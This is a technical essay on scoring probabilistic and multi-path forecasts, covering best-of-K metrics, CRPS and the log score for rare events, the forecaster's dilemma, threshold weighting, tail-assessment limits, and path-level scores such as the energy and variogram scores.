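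The correction was less reliable for Social GAN, a model of pedestrian movement trained on both the best-of-N error and another objective. It helped at the first two time steps but not at the third, where the model had not learned the distribution well enough. Thiede and Brahma recommend reporting the log likelihood at each time step alongside any best-of-N score.

A simple spread of guesses can do well on a pedestrian benchmark. In *What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction*, Schöller, Aravantinos and colleagues (2019) assumed that people keep their current speed and direction. They generated 20 samples by adding random changes of direction with a standard deviation of 25 degrees. The closest sample's displacement error averaged 0.28 metres over five scenes, compared with 0.32 for Social GAN and 0.54 for SoPhie, both neural networks.

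Without the random angles, the constant-velocity model had an error of 0.39 metres. Spreading its guesses over random angles reduced that error by more than a quarter, although the angles added no information about where people would go. The model's single forecast was also more accurate than the single forecasts of two leading networks, which had errors of 0.44 and 0.45 metres. Social GAN still did better on three of the five scenes.

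*Pedestrian motion prediction evaluation for urban autonomous driving* (2024) tested four learned models with 1, 5 and 10 samples. All four improved with more samples, but with one sample none beat the constant-velocity model. *Recent Advances in Multi-Agent Human Trajectory Prediction* (2025) warns that a model can achieve deceptively low errors just by producing many samples. Best-of-K scores are therefore comparable only when every model uses the same K, and even then they favour forecasts with too much spread.

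### Adding probabilities to the paths

Some models output a few fixed paths with a probability for each. *LMR* (2023) describes a score for such forecasts called brier-minADE. It adds (1 − p)² to the minADE, where p is the probability the model gave to the selected path.

If there are only two paths and each matches one possible outcome, this added term is the Brier score, so reporting the true probabilities gives the lowest expected penalty. This no longer holds with three paths. If the true probabilities are 50%, 30% and 20%, reporting them gives an expected penalty of 0.400, but reporting about 61%, 35% and 3% gives 0.387. The term also has no units, so its weight relative to the distance depends on whether the distance is in metres or feet.

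CRPS can use the probabilities without this problem. *From Samples to Scenarios* (Dai, Xu and colleagues, 2025) weights each path's distance to the outcome by the path's probability, and each distance between two paths by the product of their probabilities. Consider a quantity that settles at +1 with probability 90% and at −1 otherwise. A forecast with one path at each value has a best-of-two error of 0 whatever the paths' probabilities. Its expected CRPS is 0.18 if those probabilities are correct and 0.50 if they are equal.

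In *Towards Metric-Agnostic Trajectory Forecasting* (2026), a model first produces a probability distribution, and a separate procedure then selects the K paths that should do best on a particular score. This lets a forecaster submit varied paths without claiming they are equally likely. For minADE, the procedure requires a distribution over complete paths, which many motion-prediction models don't provide.

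### Models trained on their closest path

*Winner-takes-all* training uses the best-of-K idea to train the network. The network produces K paths, and each training example adjusts only the path that came closest to the outcome. *TimePre* (2025) traces the approach to 2012 work on multiple-choice learning, which was adapted to neural networks in 2017.

Under squared error, each path ends up near the average of the outcomes that are closer to it than to any other path. Two paths trained on the +1/−1 example should settle at +1 and −1, whether the true odds are even or nine to one. Their positions therefore show what could happen but not how likely it is. *Resilient Multiple Choice Learning* (2023) also notes that some paths may almost never be the closest, and so get almost no training, and that the model can be overconfident. Its method adds a separate output that learns a score for each path.

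Cortés, Rehm and Letzelter (2025), in *Winner-takes-all for Multivariate Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting*, applied the method to time series in a model called TimeMCL, which learns a probability of winning for each path. They measured "Distortion", the distance from the realised path to the closest of 16 forecast paths, on six datasets. One version of TimeMCL had the lowest Distortion on three of them (solar power, road traffic and taxi rides). Its paths were also much smoother than those of its rivals, because each path is an average over a group of many possible futures, and this averaging smooths out variation just as it does in a mean forecast that is too smooth.

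Dai and colleagues reran TimeMCL on five datasets and compared it with several other models, including TimeGrad, which generates random sample paths. They define Distortion as the RMSE of the closest path.

| Dataset | Distortion, TimeMCL | Distortion, TimeGrad | CRPS, TimeMCL | CRPS, TimeGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 0.607 | 0.731 | 0.370 | 0.232 |
| Exchange rates | 1.08 | 1.37 | 1.12 | 0.845 |
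| Solar power | 0.462 | 0.550 | 0.290 | 0.241 |
| Road traffic | 0.454 | 0.561 | 0.262 | 0.162 |
| Wikipedia views | 1.49 | 1.64 | 0.640 | 0.517 |

TimeMCL has better Distortion but worse CRPS on every dataset, as one would expect from a model whose training concentrates on the closest path.

Dai and colleagues' model, TimePrism, also uses winner-takes-all training but learns to predict which path will win. It combines 25 trends with 25 seasonal patterns, which gives 625 paths with a probability for each. TimePrism had the lowest Distortion on all five datasets and the lowest CRPS on all but Wikipedia views.

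The Distortion comparison gives TimePrism an advantage because it uses the closest of TimePrism's 625 paths but the closest of only 100 samples from the other models. A version with only 16 paths still had lower Distortion than every other model on solar power, traffic and Wikipedia views, but not on electricity or exchange rates. The CRPS results are stronger evidence, since extra paths improve CRPS only if they make the weighted distribution more accurate.

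Much of TimePrism's lead on solar power must come from better accuracy rather than from its set of scenarios, because a version with a single path, which can't represent separate futures, still beat the best rival. This version had a CRPS of 0.199, compared with 0.236 for the rival. Its Distortion was 0.266, compared with 0.586 for the closest of the rival's 100 samples.

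## How much credit does a forecaster get for warning of a rare event?

Suppose a quantity stays at 0 in 99% of cases and jumps to 100 in the other 1%, with no sign beforehand of which cases will jump. An honest forecaster gives the jump a 1% chance every time. The table compares this forecast with always forecasting 0, forecasting the mean as a single value, and giving an exaggerated warning.

| Forecast | Expected CRPS | Ensemble-mean RMSE |
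|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 1.00 | 10.00 |
| The single value 1 | 1.98 | 9.95 |
| 1% chance of a jump | 0.99 | 9.95 |
| 5% chance of a jump | 1.15 | 10.72 |

The honest warning and the single value 1 have the same mean, so they have the same RMSE. The single value has a clearly worse CRPS because it is wrong by 1 in every ordinary case and by 99 whenever there is a jump. But a forecaster who never mentions the jump gets a CRPS of 1.00, only 1% worse than that of the honest warning.

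Let q be the forecast probability of a jump and p the true probability. For forecasts that use only the values 0 and 100, CRPS is 100 times the Brier score for a jump, so the earlier formula for the expected Brier score gives

expected CRPS = 100p(1 − p) + 100(q − p)².

The first term is the honest forecaster's score. The second is the excess, the jump size times (q − p)². The excess is 100 × 0.01² = 0.01 for silence and 100 × 0.04² = 0.16 for the 5% warning. A 2% warning gets the same score as silence because both are one percentage point from the true probability of 1%. A forecaster who states more than double the true probability therefore scores worse than one who gives no warning.

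If a jump of 100 has probability p, a forecast that leaves it out has an expected CRPS of 100p, and a forecast that gives it probability p has an expected CRPS of 100p(1 − p). Including the jump therefore lowers the expected score by a fraction p, which is 10% for an event with a 10% chance and 0.1% for an event with a 0.1% chance. This fraction doesn't depend on the size of the jump, because a larger jump raises both scores in proportion.

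The warning can be worth much more than 1% to someone who acts on it. Suppose the jump is a loss of 100 and protection against it costs 0.50 per case. If a user believes the silent forecaster, they never buy protection and lose 1.00 per case on average. If they believe the honest forecaster, they always buy it and pay 0.50. CRPS gives the warning little credit because it averages the pinball loss over all quantile levels, and the two forecasts differ only in the top 1% of levels, which are the ones that matter to this user. At every level up to 99%, both forecasts have a quantile of 0.

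### What the log score does with silence

The log score, applied here to the probability of what happened, makes silence infinitely bad after a single jump.

| Forecast chance of a jump | Expected CRPS | Expected log score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | Infinite |
| 0.01% | 1.00 | 0.092 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.056 |
| 5% | 1.15 | 0.081 |

When the true probability of a jump is 1%, a forecast of 0.01% gets a better expected CRPS than a forecast of 5%, but a worse expected log score. CRPS depends on the difference between the forecast and the true probability, which is smaller for 0.01%. For rare events the log score depends mostly on their ratio, and 0.01% is too low by a factor of 100 while 5% is too high by a factor of five. The log score is the better guide for anyone who would suffer more from an unforeseen jump than from some false alarms.

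### Ensembles that are silent by accident

If a jump has a 1% chance and a forecaster draws 50 members at random from the true distribution, the chance that none of them jumps is 0.99⁵⁰, or 61%. The forecaster would need 299 members for a 95% chance of including at least one jump. If no member jumps but a jump occurs, the log score calculated from the share of members that jump is infinite, but this doesn't show that the underlying forecast ruled out a jump.

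Sampling can also cancel the credit that CRPS gives an honest forecast. With M random draws from the true distribution, plain CRPS is higher on average by a factor of 1 + 1/M. An honest 50-member ensemble therefore averages 0.99 × 1.02, or about 1.01, which is worse than the score of 1 for never warning. In general, an honest ensemble beats never warning on plain CRPS only if it has more than 1/p − 1 members, where p is the event's probability, so here it needs more than 99.

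The reason is that a 50-member ensemble can only give probabilities in multiples of 2%. The closest values to the true 1% are 0% and 2%, and both score 1.00. Fair CRPS corrects for the sampling and brings the honest forecaster's average score back to 0.99, although most of the individual ensembles still contain no jump.

### About 1,500 cases for a lead of 1%

Even with exact probabilities, an honest forecaster's lead over a silent one takes a long time to show. In the 99% of cases without a jump, the silent forecaster scores 0 and the honest one scores 0.01, and so loses by 0.01. When the quantity jumps, the silent forecaster scores 100 and the honest one scores 98.01, and so wins by 1.99.

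The average lead is 0.01 per case, and the standard deviation of the difference is 0.199. After n independent cases, the standard error of the average is 0.199/√n. The expected lead reaches 1.96 standard errors, the usual mark for statistical significance, when

n = (1.96 × 0.199 / 0.01)² ≈ 1,500.

That is more than four years of daily forecasts, with about 15 jumps. Neighbouring days are rarely independent, so a real record would usually have to be longer. A record of only 100 cases has a 37% chance of containing no jumps, in which case a forecast that never warns of one scores better.

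### The forecaster's dilemma

Ordinary cases should be scored too, even though they seem to reveal little, because scoring only the cases in which the quantity jumped rewards a forecaster for always predicting a jump. In those cases, a forecast probability q of a jump scores 100(1 − q)², where lower is better. A forecaster who honestly gives a probability of 1% scores 98.01, while one who always predicts a jump with certainty gets a perfect 0. Over all cases, the second forecaster would average 99.

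If people examine forecasts only after a catastrophe, always predicting one is a good strategy. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) named this problem in *Forecaster's Dilemma*. One of their examples is the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. In 2012, after a trial over the failure to warn the public, an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of involuntary manslaughter. The scientists won their appeal in 2015.

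Lerch and colleagues demonstrated the effect with 10,000 simulated outcomes. Each outcome was the sum of a predictable part with variance 1/3 and unpredictable noise with variance 2/3. One forecaster knew the predictable part and reported the correct distribution. Another always reported N(0,1), the distribution of all outcomes. A third, the "extremist", knew the predictable part but added 2.5 to every forecast. The table gives their scores on all cases and on the largest 5% of outcomes, those above 1.64.

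| Forecaster | Squared error of the mean, all cases | Squared error, largest outcomes | CRPS, all cases | CRPS, largest outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.67 | 2.12 | 0.46 | 0.96 |
| Always N(0,1) | 0.99 | 4.30 | 0.57 | 1.48 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 | 2.05 | 0.79 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster overall but the best on the selected cases. Much of the size of a very large outcome usually comes from unpredictable noise. When the outcome was 2, the correct forecast's mean averaged 0.67, while the extremist's averaged 3.17, which is slightly closer. The extremist's advantage depends on outcomes being hard to predict. When Lerch and colleagues made the noise small enough, the correct forecaster did best on the selected cases too.

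The same reversal appears in real forecasts of US economic growth from 1985 to 2011. Four quarters ahead, a model whose parameters and volatility could change over time had a CRPS of 0.329, better than the 0.359 of a simpler baseline. In the roughly 10% of quarters with growth below 0.1%, the baseline looked better, at 0.870 against 0.970. When only the quarters with the highest inflation were scored, all four models in the study seemed better at forecasting inflation a year ahead than in the current quarter.

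*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) shows that sorting the cases by outcome causes the bias, even if the evaluator keeps every group. Its example is a shopkeeper who runs out of strawberries by midday and then asks whether the forecast had predicted such high demand. Even a reliable forecast will tend to look too low on such days. Sorting by forecast avoids the problem. The evaluator can take all the cases with a 1% warning and check whether about 1% of them jumped.

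Giving the rare cases extra weight is a milder version of the same mistake. As Lerch and colleagues explain, multiplying a proper score by a weight that depends on the outcome makes it improper. A forecaster then gets the best expected score by reporting the true density multiplied by the weight and rescaled to total 1. If the true chance of a jump is 1% and each jump counts ten times, the best probability to report is 0.10/(0.10 + 0.99), or 9.2%.

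### Weighting thresholds instead of cases

Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Comparing Density Forecasts Using Threshold- and Quantile-Weighted Scoring Rules*, used Matheson and Winkler's option of weighting the thresholds to emphasise extremes without this flaw. Their *threshold-weighted CRPS* puts the weight inside the integral:

twCRPS(F, y) = ∫ w(z) (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz,

where w(z) is a weight that is never negative. To concentrate on high values, an evaluator can set w(z) to 1 at and above a threshold r and to 0 below it. Every case still counts, including those in which nothing happened, and the penalty at each threshold is still a Brier score. The weighted score is therefore proper.

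With a threshold of 1.64, the simulation by Lerch and colleagues again ranks the forecasters in the proper order, with scores of 0.018 for the correct forecaster, 0.019 for the N(0,1) forecaster and 0.575 for the extremist. The more flexible growth model also scores better than the baseline again, at 0.062 against 0.068.

scoringrules' *Weighted scoring rules* describes another way to calculate the score, which is to transform the forecast and the outcome and then apply ordinary CRPS. With a threshold of 50, the transformation raises every value below 50 to 50 and leaves the rest alone. In the jump example, 0 becomes 50 and 100 stays at 100, so the jump is now half as large and all the scores are halved.

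| Forecast | Ordinary CRPS | Threshold-weighted CRPS, r = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% chance of a jump | 0.99 | 0.495 |
| Always 0 | 1.00 | 0.500 |
| 5% chance of a jump | 1.15 | 0.575 |

The forecasters rank in the same order, and the honest forecaster still leads by 1%. In absolute terms, the lead and the standard deviation of the difference both halve, so it still takes about 1,500 cases to establish the lead. A higher threshold would shrink the numbers further without changing the ranking, the percentage lead or the number of cases needed.

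Weighting does change the ranking when forecasts differ below the threshold. Suppose a forecaster gives the jump the correct 1% chance but forecasts 2 instead of 0 for the ordinary cases. Ordinary CRPS rises to 2.95, much worse than silence, while the weighted score is still 0.495, slightly better than silence. Forecasting the single value 1, which had nearly double the CRPS of silence, ties with silence on the weighted score because neither forecast gives any probability to values above 50. The weighted score is useful for someone who cares only about high values. Researchers have also used it to train forecast models.

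Weighting the score toward values above a threshold does not make up for a shortage of events. Lerch and colleagues drew samples of 100 outcomes from a distribution with a heavy upper tail, meaning that very high values are relatively likely. They compared a normal forecast with an equal mixture of the normal and the true distribution. The mixture is the better forecast under every proper scoring rule. But as they raised the threshold, significance tests based on the weighted score came out in favor of the mixture less often and the normal more often.

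In many of these samples, no outcome exceeded the highest thresholds. The weighted score then depends only on how much probability each forecast put above them, and the forecast that put less there scores better. For the same reason, a forecast that never warns of a jump gets a perfect score in the jump example until the first jump. The unweighted scores did not have this problem. Lerch and colleagues also cite the Neyman–Pearson lemma. It implies that if one of two forecasts is exactly right, the most powerful test compares the probability densities they gave to all the observed outcomes, as the ordinary log score does.

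Threshold-weighted CRPS may also fail to be strictly proper within the region of interest, depending on the weight function. *Localizing strictly proper scoring rules* proposes an alternative based on *censoring*, which keeps the shape of the forecast inside the region and ignores its shape elsewhere. In its simplest form, an outcome inside the region gets the usual log score, and any other outcome gets the log score of the total probability forecast outside the region. The paper reports that the extra information gives more powerful tests. In the jump example, only one possible value lies above the threshold, so the censored log score is the same as the earlier log score, and a forecast that gives the jump zero probability again scores infinitely badly if the jump occurs.

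### Why an average score can miss the tail

Many users need more than the chance of one event. An engineer designing a flood wall needs to know how quickly the probability falls at higher water levels. *Extreme events evaluation using CRPS distributions* (Taillardat, Fougères and colleagues, 2019) describes this with the *tail index*, which is higher when the probability falls more slowly. In its example, two distributions both have a median of 1, but their tail indices are 1 and 1.1. The level expected once in 100 years is 99 under the first and 138 under the second.

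They prove that the expected CRPS, with or without threshold weights, cannot reliably detect such differences. For any true distribution, one can construct a forecast with a different tail index whose expected score is as close to the best possible as one likes. The forecast copies the true distribution up to some very high level and replaces everything above it. As that level rises, less probability lies above it, so the effect on the score shrinks towards zero.

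Suppose there is also a 0.01% chance of a jump to 10,000. This contributes 1 to the mean, as much as the jumps to 100. A forecaster who leaves it out has a cumulative distribution that is wrong by 0.0001 at every threshold between 0 and 10,000. This adds 10,000 × 0.0001² = 0.0001 to the expected CRPS, which is 1.99 for a forecaster who includes both jumps. Leaving out the larger jump therefore omits half of the mean but raises the expected score by only 0.005%.

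The log score would become infinite at the first jump to 10,000, though this would take 10,000 cases on average. It is much less sensitive to the opposite mistake. If the jump to 10,000 cannot happen but a forecaster gives it a 0.01% chance, the forecast's highest possible value is a hundred times too high, yet the expected log score rises only from 0.0560 to 0.0561 and CRPS from 0.9900 to 0.9901.

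*Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* (Brehmer and Strokorb, 2019) proves that, under any proper scoring rule with finite expected scores, a forecast with the wrong tail can have an expected score arbitrarily close to that of the true distribution. The proof takes the true distribution G and a distribution F with a heavier tail, and mixes a small share λ of F into G. As λ shrinks, the expected score of the mixture approaches that of G. But the mixture has the heavy tail of F for every λ above zero, because even a tiny share of F dominates at high enough values.

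Asking forecasters for the tail property directly, as a single number, doesn't help. For example, if the property is the highest possible value, a suitable scoring function would always give the right answer a better expected score than any other. With two distributions whose highest values are 100 and 10,000, the answer 100 would score better under the first and 10,000 under the second. In a mixture of the two distributions, the difference between the answers' expected scores changes linearly with the mixture weight, so at some weight the answers would tie. But the highest value of every such mixture is 10,000, so that answer should always score better, and no such scoring function can exist. Brehmer and Strokorb show that the same argument rules out a scoring function for the tail index.

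These proofs concern forecasts built to escape detection, with errors as far out in the tail as necessary. Given enough years, CRPS or the log score may still detect an error in the probability of a once-a-year flood. But the proofs do mean that a nearly perfect average score is no evidence that a forecast's tail is right beyond the range of the data. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) acknowledges this limit when comparing models by their average scores.

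### Scoring a high quantile, or the scores themselves

Brehmer and Strokorb point out that users often need something less extreme than the tail index, such as a high quantile or the *expected shortfall*, the average outcome beyond such a quantile. Pinball loss can score a quantile, and other functions can score the quantile and the expected shortfall together.

In the jump example, the honest forecast's 99.5% quantile is 100, because the chance of a jump is more than 0.5%. A forecast that gives no warning has a quantile of 0. The expected pinball loss is 0.495 for the honest forecast and 0.995 for the other, so the warning roughly halves the loss instead of reducing it by 1%. That reduction is much closer to what the warning was worth to the user who could buy protection.

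But the larger lead is no easier to establish. The honest forecaster loses by 0.5 in each ordinary case and wins by 99.5 when a jump occurs, so the lead again takes about 1,500 cases to reach 1.96 standard errors. The score also can't distinguish a 1% warning from a 5% warning, since both have a 99.5% quantile of 100. Brehmer and Strokorb warn more generally that scores for extreme quantities can vary so much from case to case that practical samples are too small.

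Taillardat and colleagues propose looking at the whole distribution of CRPS values instead of the average. They start with the *climatological* forecast, which ignores current information and always reports the long-run distribution of outcomes. When outcomes are very high, the CRPS values of this forecast have the same kind of tail as the outcomes. The CRPS values of a forecaster with useful information about extremes should depart from that pattern. The proposed index measures how far they do, compared with those of the climatological forecast.

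A simulation tested the index on a million outcomes, each drawn from an exponential distribution whose mean varied from case to case. The ideal forecaster knew the mean, and others knew it only partly. The index ranked these forecasters correctly at thresholds up to the very highest outcomes.

Applying the index to real forecasts is harder because it requires a choice of threshold and its derivation assumes independent cases. The simulation supports the conjecture that a higher index means a better tail, but doesn't prove it. The forecasts must also be reliable. Taillardat and colleagues included forecasters who multiplied the correct mean by a constant, and these got a higher index than the ideal forecaster. The index uses only cases with high outcomes, so, as in the forecaster's dilemma, it rewards exaggeration unless reliability is checked separately.

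Average CRPS penalized these exaggerations sensibly. Forecasts that were 10%, 40% and 80% too high scored 0.5%, 7% and 23% above the ideal, compared with 14% for the climatological forecast. Taillardat and colleagues object that a score for extremes should rate the exaggerated forecasts better than the climatological one, because they have the right type of tail and it doesn't. That is reasonable if only the type of tail matters, but a user who needs actual water levels would hardly want forecasts that are 80% too high.

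### AI weather models and the extremes of August 2022

Almeida, Fernández-Torres and colleagues tested how well machine-learned models anticipate extreme weather in *On the Predictive Skill of Artificial Intelligence-based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026). They made 50-member ensembles from three models that normally give a single forecast (FuXi, GraphCast and SFNO) by disturbing the starting conditions in four ways. Two of the methods add random but spatially smooth noise, and the other two use the model itself to find disturbances that grow quickly. They also included ECMWF's physical ensemble and its machine-learned ensemble, AIFS ENS, in the comparison.

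The forecasts covered August 2022, up to ten days ahead, on a one-degree grid. That month, Pakistan had catastrophic floods and southern China had a record heatwave. A daily value counted as extreme if it was above a high percentile of the 1990–2020 climate, usually the 99th.

Almeida and colleagues scored the forecasts with the *ROC skill score*, a measure of discrimination. Suppose a user issues a warning whenever the forecast probability reaches some level. The hit rate is the share of events that had a warning, and the false-alarm rate is the share of non-events that had one. Plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every warning level gives a curve. The area under it is the chance that a randomly chosen event had a higher forecast probability than a randomly chosen non-event, with ties counting half. The skill score rescales this area so that 0 is no better than chance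 and 1 is perfect.

The measure uses both events and non-events, so a forecaster who always warns scores 0. A constant probability also scores 0, even if it is correct. In the jump example, giving no warning, warning at 1% and warning at 5% all score 0 because none of them distinguishes one case from another. Dividing all the probabilities by ten would leave the score unchanged, so the measure doesn't test whether they are right and can only complement CRPS, not replace it.

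Around the world, skill fell as the events became rarer, from the 90th to the 99.5th percentile. It was lowest for precipitation and highest for the large-scale pressure pattern. The two regional events showed the same contrast between rain and temperature:

- For extreme rain in Pakistan, the best GraphCast ensemble scored about 0.86 one day ahead, and one version stayed above 0.6 for seven days. FuXi fell from 0.83 to 0.32 over the forecast period, and SFNO never reached 0.44.
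- For extreme heat in China, GraphCast scored about 0.94 one day ahead, close to the 0.96 of AIFS ENS. It was significantly better than ECMWF's physical ensemble for up to six days.

Every method of disturbing the starting conditions improved on the single forecasts. AIFS ENS performed best overall and was significantly better than the physical ensemble up to five days ahead for the rain and six for the heat. The choice among the three single-forecast models mattered much more than the method of disturbance, which explained less than 10% of the variation in global CRPS and RMSE. The simple noise did about as well as the methods that needed more computation.

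The test covers a single month, and neighbouring grid cells share the same storm or heatwave, so the number of independent extremes is much smaller than the number of scored values. Almeida and colleagues allowed for correlation in space and time in their significance tests. They also caution that ERA5, the reconstruction they use as a record of the actual weather, is less reliable for rain in the tropics and in places with few observations. Both conditions apply to the Pakistan floods, so they trust the ranking of the models there more than the scores.

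## What do step-by-step scores miss about the path as a whole?

When a forecast covers H steps, the usual CRPS is an average over the columns of the forecast table:

average CRPS = (1/H) Σ CRPS(Fₕ, yₕ).

CRPS summed over steps compares the marginal distribution Fₕ with the outcome yₕ at each step h. No term in the sum involves more than one step, so shuffling the sampled values among paths at each step does not change the score. The same is true of ensemble-mean RMSE, member RMSE and a log score averaged over steps.

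The average of the per-step scores is still proper, because a forecaster who reports the true joint distribution also reports the true marginals. But it is not strictly proper for whole paths, because every joint distribution with the right marginals has the same best expected score, no matter how many forecast cases are scored.

### A sign that persists

Suppose a quantity is +1 or −1 with equal probability at step 1 and keeps the same value at step 2. Only two paths can occur, (+1, +1) and (−1, −1). One forecaster submits these two paths in equal numbers. Another redraws the sign at each step, so each of the four possible paths has a probability of 25%. A third always switches the sign at step 2, so half of its paths are (+1, −1) and half are (−1, +1).

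| Forecast | Ensemble-mean RMSE | CRPS per step | Energy score | Variogram score | CRPS of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its sign (true) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.707 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Redraws its sign | 1 | 0.5 | 0.854 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| Always switches sign | 1 | 0.5 | 1.293 | 2 | 2.00 |

At each step, all three forecasts give +1 and −1 equal probability, so they tie on RMSE and CRPS even though they differ in how the steps are related. The true chance of two −1s in a row is 50%, but the redrawing forecast puts it at 25% and the switching forecast at 0%. A business that can survive one bad period but not two needs this probability to be right. The gap widens over ten steps, where the true chance of all −1s is still 50% but the redrawing forecast puts it at about 0.1%.

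The last three columns of the table come from scores that do look at whole paths.

### The energy score

Gneiting and Raftery's *energy score* is CRPS with the distance between two numbers replaced by the distance between two paths:

ES(P, y) = E‖X − y‖ − ½ E‖X − X′‖.

X and X′ are independent paths drawn from the forecast P, and y is the realised path. The double bars stand for straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences at each step. With a single step, the energy score is ordinary CRPS. The score is strictly proper for distributions over paths with finite means, so only the true joint distribution achieves the best expected score.

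Suppose the realised path is (+1, +1). Half of the sign-keeping paths match it exactly. The others are wrong by 2 at both steps, a distance of √(2² + 2²), or 2.83, so the average distance is 1.414. Two randomly drawn members are also 1.414 apart on average, and

ES = 1.414 − 0.707 = 0.707.

The four redrawn paths are 0, 2, 2 and 2.83 away from the outcome, an average of 1.707. The average distance between two random members is also 1.707, so the score is 0.854. By symmetry, each forecast gets the same score if the outcome is (−1, −1) instead.

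The square root in the energy score's distance links the steps. An error of 2 at both steps gives a distance of 2.83, less than twice the distance of 2 from an error at one step, so it matters whether errors occur together or separately. Without the root, this link disappears. Pic, Dombry and colleagues (2024) note in *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation* that if the distances are squared, the energy score becomes the squared error of the mean path.

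### A formula that looks like the energy score

Another way to measure the distance between two paths is to add up the absolute differences at each step. Putting that distance into the energy formula gives

E Σ|Xₕ − yₕ| − ½ E Σ|Xₕ − X′ₕ|.

This formula is the sum of the CRPS at each step, because the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations. It therefore doesn't score the path as a whole. In the example, the sign-keeping paths are 0 or 4 away from the outcome, and the redrawn paths are 0, 2, 2 or 4 away. The average distance is 2 and the spread term is 1 for both forecasts, so both score 1, which is twice the per-step CRPS of 0.5.

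Baron, Oreshkin and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiently Generating Correlated Sample Paths from Multi-step Time Series Foundation Models*, define exactly this sum and call it the CRPS of a joint predictive distribution. They use it correctly, to judge the marginals, and add a different score to judge the correlation between steps. But someone who saw only the name and formula could easily mistake it for the energy score. A quick test of any supposed path score is whether shuffling the columns of the ensemble can change its expected value.

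### The variogram score

Baron and colleagues' additional score is the *variogram score*, which Scheuerer and Hamill proposed in 2015 to check dependence more directly. It compares the predicted and actual differences between pairs of steps:

VS(P, y) = Σ wᵢⱼ (|yᵢ − yⱼ|^p − E|Xᵢ − Xⱼ|^p)².

The sum runs over pairs of steps i and j. The weights wᵢⱼ are usually all 1, though an evaluator can give more weight to pairs of steps that are close together. The order p is usually 0.5 or 1. Some versions count each pair once, some count it twice, and some average over the pairs, so scores from different papers may not be comparable.

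In the example, the two steps are always equal, and the sign-keeping forecast predicts this exactly, so it scores 0 with p = 0.5 and the pair counted once. Half of the redrawn paths have a difference of 2 between the steps and the other half have none, so the average of |X₁ − X₂|^0.5 is √2/2, or about 0.707. Squaring this gives a score of 0.5.

The score depends only on differences between steps, so an error shared by all steps does not change it. Adding 100 to every value of every sign-keeping path would leave the score at a perfect 0. The all-zero ensemble also scores 0 here, although neither of its values can occur. In a simulation with two correlated steps, *Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation* confirmed that the variogram score did not distinguish the true distribution from one with both means shifted by the same amount. The score also doesn't depend on the direction of a change, because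 it uses absolute differences. If a quantity always rises from −1 to +1, a forecast that it will always fall from +1 to −1 gets a perfect score.

The variogram score is proper but not strictly proper, and it is useful only alongside a score that evaluates the values themselves, such as CRPS. CRPS penalizes a bias shared across steps, while the variogram score penalizes forecasts whose steps move together too much or too little.

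### How strongly does the energy score react to wrong dependence?

In principle, the energy score doesn't need to be paired with another score, but it can worsen only slightly when a forecast gets the dependence between steps wrong. Suppose both steps follow N(0,1) and always take the same value. The true distribution has an expected energy score of 0.798. A forecast with the right marginals that treats the steps as independent scores 0.857, only 7% worse, even though it misses a perfect correlation. A forecast with the right correlation that is about 0.4 too high at both steps would score the same.

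Pinson and Tastu concluded from a 2013 simulation that the energy score is poor at distinguishing dependence structures, which made other researchers wary of the score. *Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation* repeated the simulation with two normally distributed steps, 512 forecast cases and 16,384 paths per forecast. When the true correlation was −0.8 and the forecast correlation was 0.3, the energy score was only about 5% worse than for the true distribution, while the variogram score of order 1 was about 25% worse.

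*Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation* argues that small percentage changes like these can still be easy to detect if they vary little from case to case. In the paper's significance tests, the energy score detected wrong correlations about as well as the variogram score did. This is a fair objection to dismissing the energy score, but it doesn't help someone reading a results table without any measure of noise. There, a 2% difference in energy score looks negligible but may reflect a serious mistake about how the steps depend on each other.

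The weakness also matters more when forecasts have other faults. Errors in the marginals make up much of the energy score, so a modest improvement in the average path can outweigh badly wrong dependence between steps. Pic and colleagues add that the score distinguishes forecasts less well as the number of steps grows.

### Scoring a total

Often the user cares about one particular feature of the path, such as total demand over a week. The evaluator can then add up each member's steps, add up the steps of the realised path, and apply ordinary CRPS to the totals:

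CRPS of the total = CRPS(distribution of Σ Xₕ, Σ yₕ).

Pic and colleagues prove that transforming the forecast and the outcome in the same way before applying a proper score gives another proper score. For example, if the transformation sums the steps of each path, the true distribution of paths gives the true distribution of totals, and no other distribution of totals has a better expected CRPS.

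In the example, the true total is +2 or −2. If the outcome is +2, the sign-keeping forecast's cumulative distribution is off by 0.5 everywhere between −2 and +2, so its CRPS is 4 × 0.5² = 1.00. The redrawing forecast assigns a 25% probability to −2, 50% to 0 and 25% to +2, so its CRPS is 2 × 0.25² + 2 × 0.75² = 1.25. Over ten steps, the true total would have a standard deviation of 10, but the redrawing forecast's total would have one of 3.2 because its ups and downs mostly cancel.

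The same approach works for the highest value on the path or the first step where it crosses a threshold. Each score measures only one feature of the path. A forecast with the paths (+2, 0) and (−2, 0) would also score 1.00 on the total, although it is wrong at both steps.

In *Scan-Parallel Variational Inference for event-driven Latent Jump Models*, Bansal, Chen and Scott (2026) forecast the electricity demand of 18 British households for each of the next 30 minutes. They used CRPS to score the total consumption over the half hour, the quantity needed for schemes that shift demand. Their own model represents demand as a series of sudden jumps, such as appliances switching on and off. The results below are for forecasts made with 512 minutes of history.

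| Model | CRPS per minute (scaled) | RMSE (watts) | CRPS of total (kWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent jump model | 0.0495 | 552 | 0.0630 |
| SDE Matching | 0.0544 | 567 | 0.0705 |
| Latent neural stochastic flow | 0.0588 | 602 | 0.0779 |

All three scores ranked the models in the same order, and they did so again with 1,024 and 2,048 minutes of history. In this case, someone interested in the total could have chosen the right model from the step-by-step scores. Bansal and colleagues call the last column "energy CRPS" because it measures electrical energy; it is unrelated to the energy score.

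### CRPS-Sum and the forecasts it cannot tell apart

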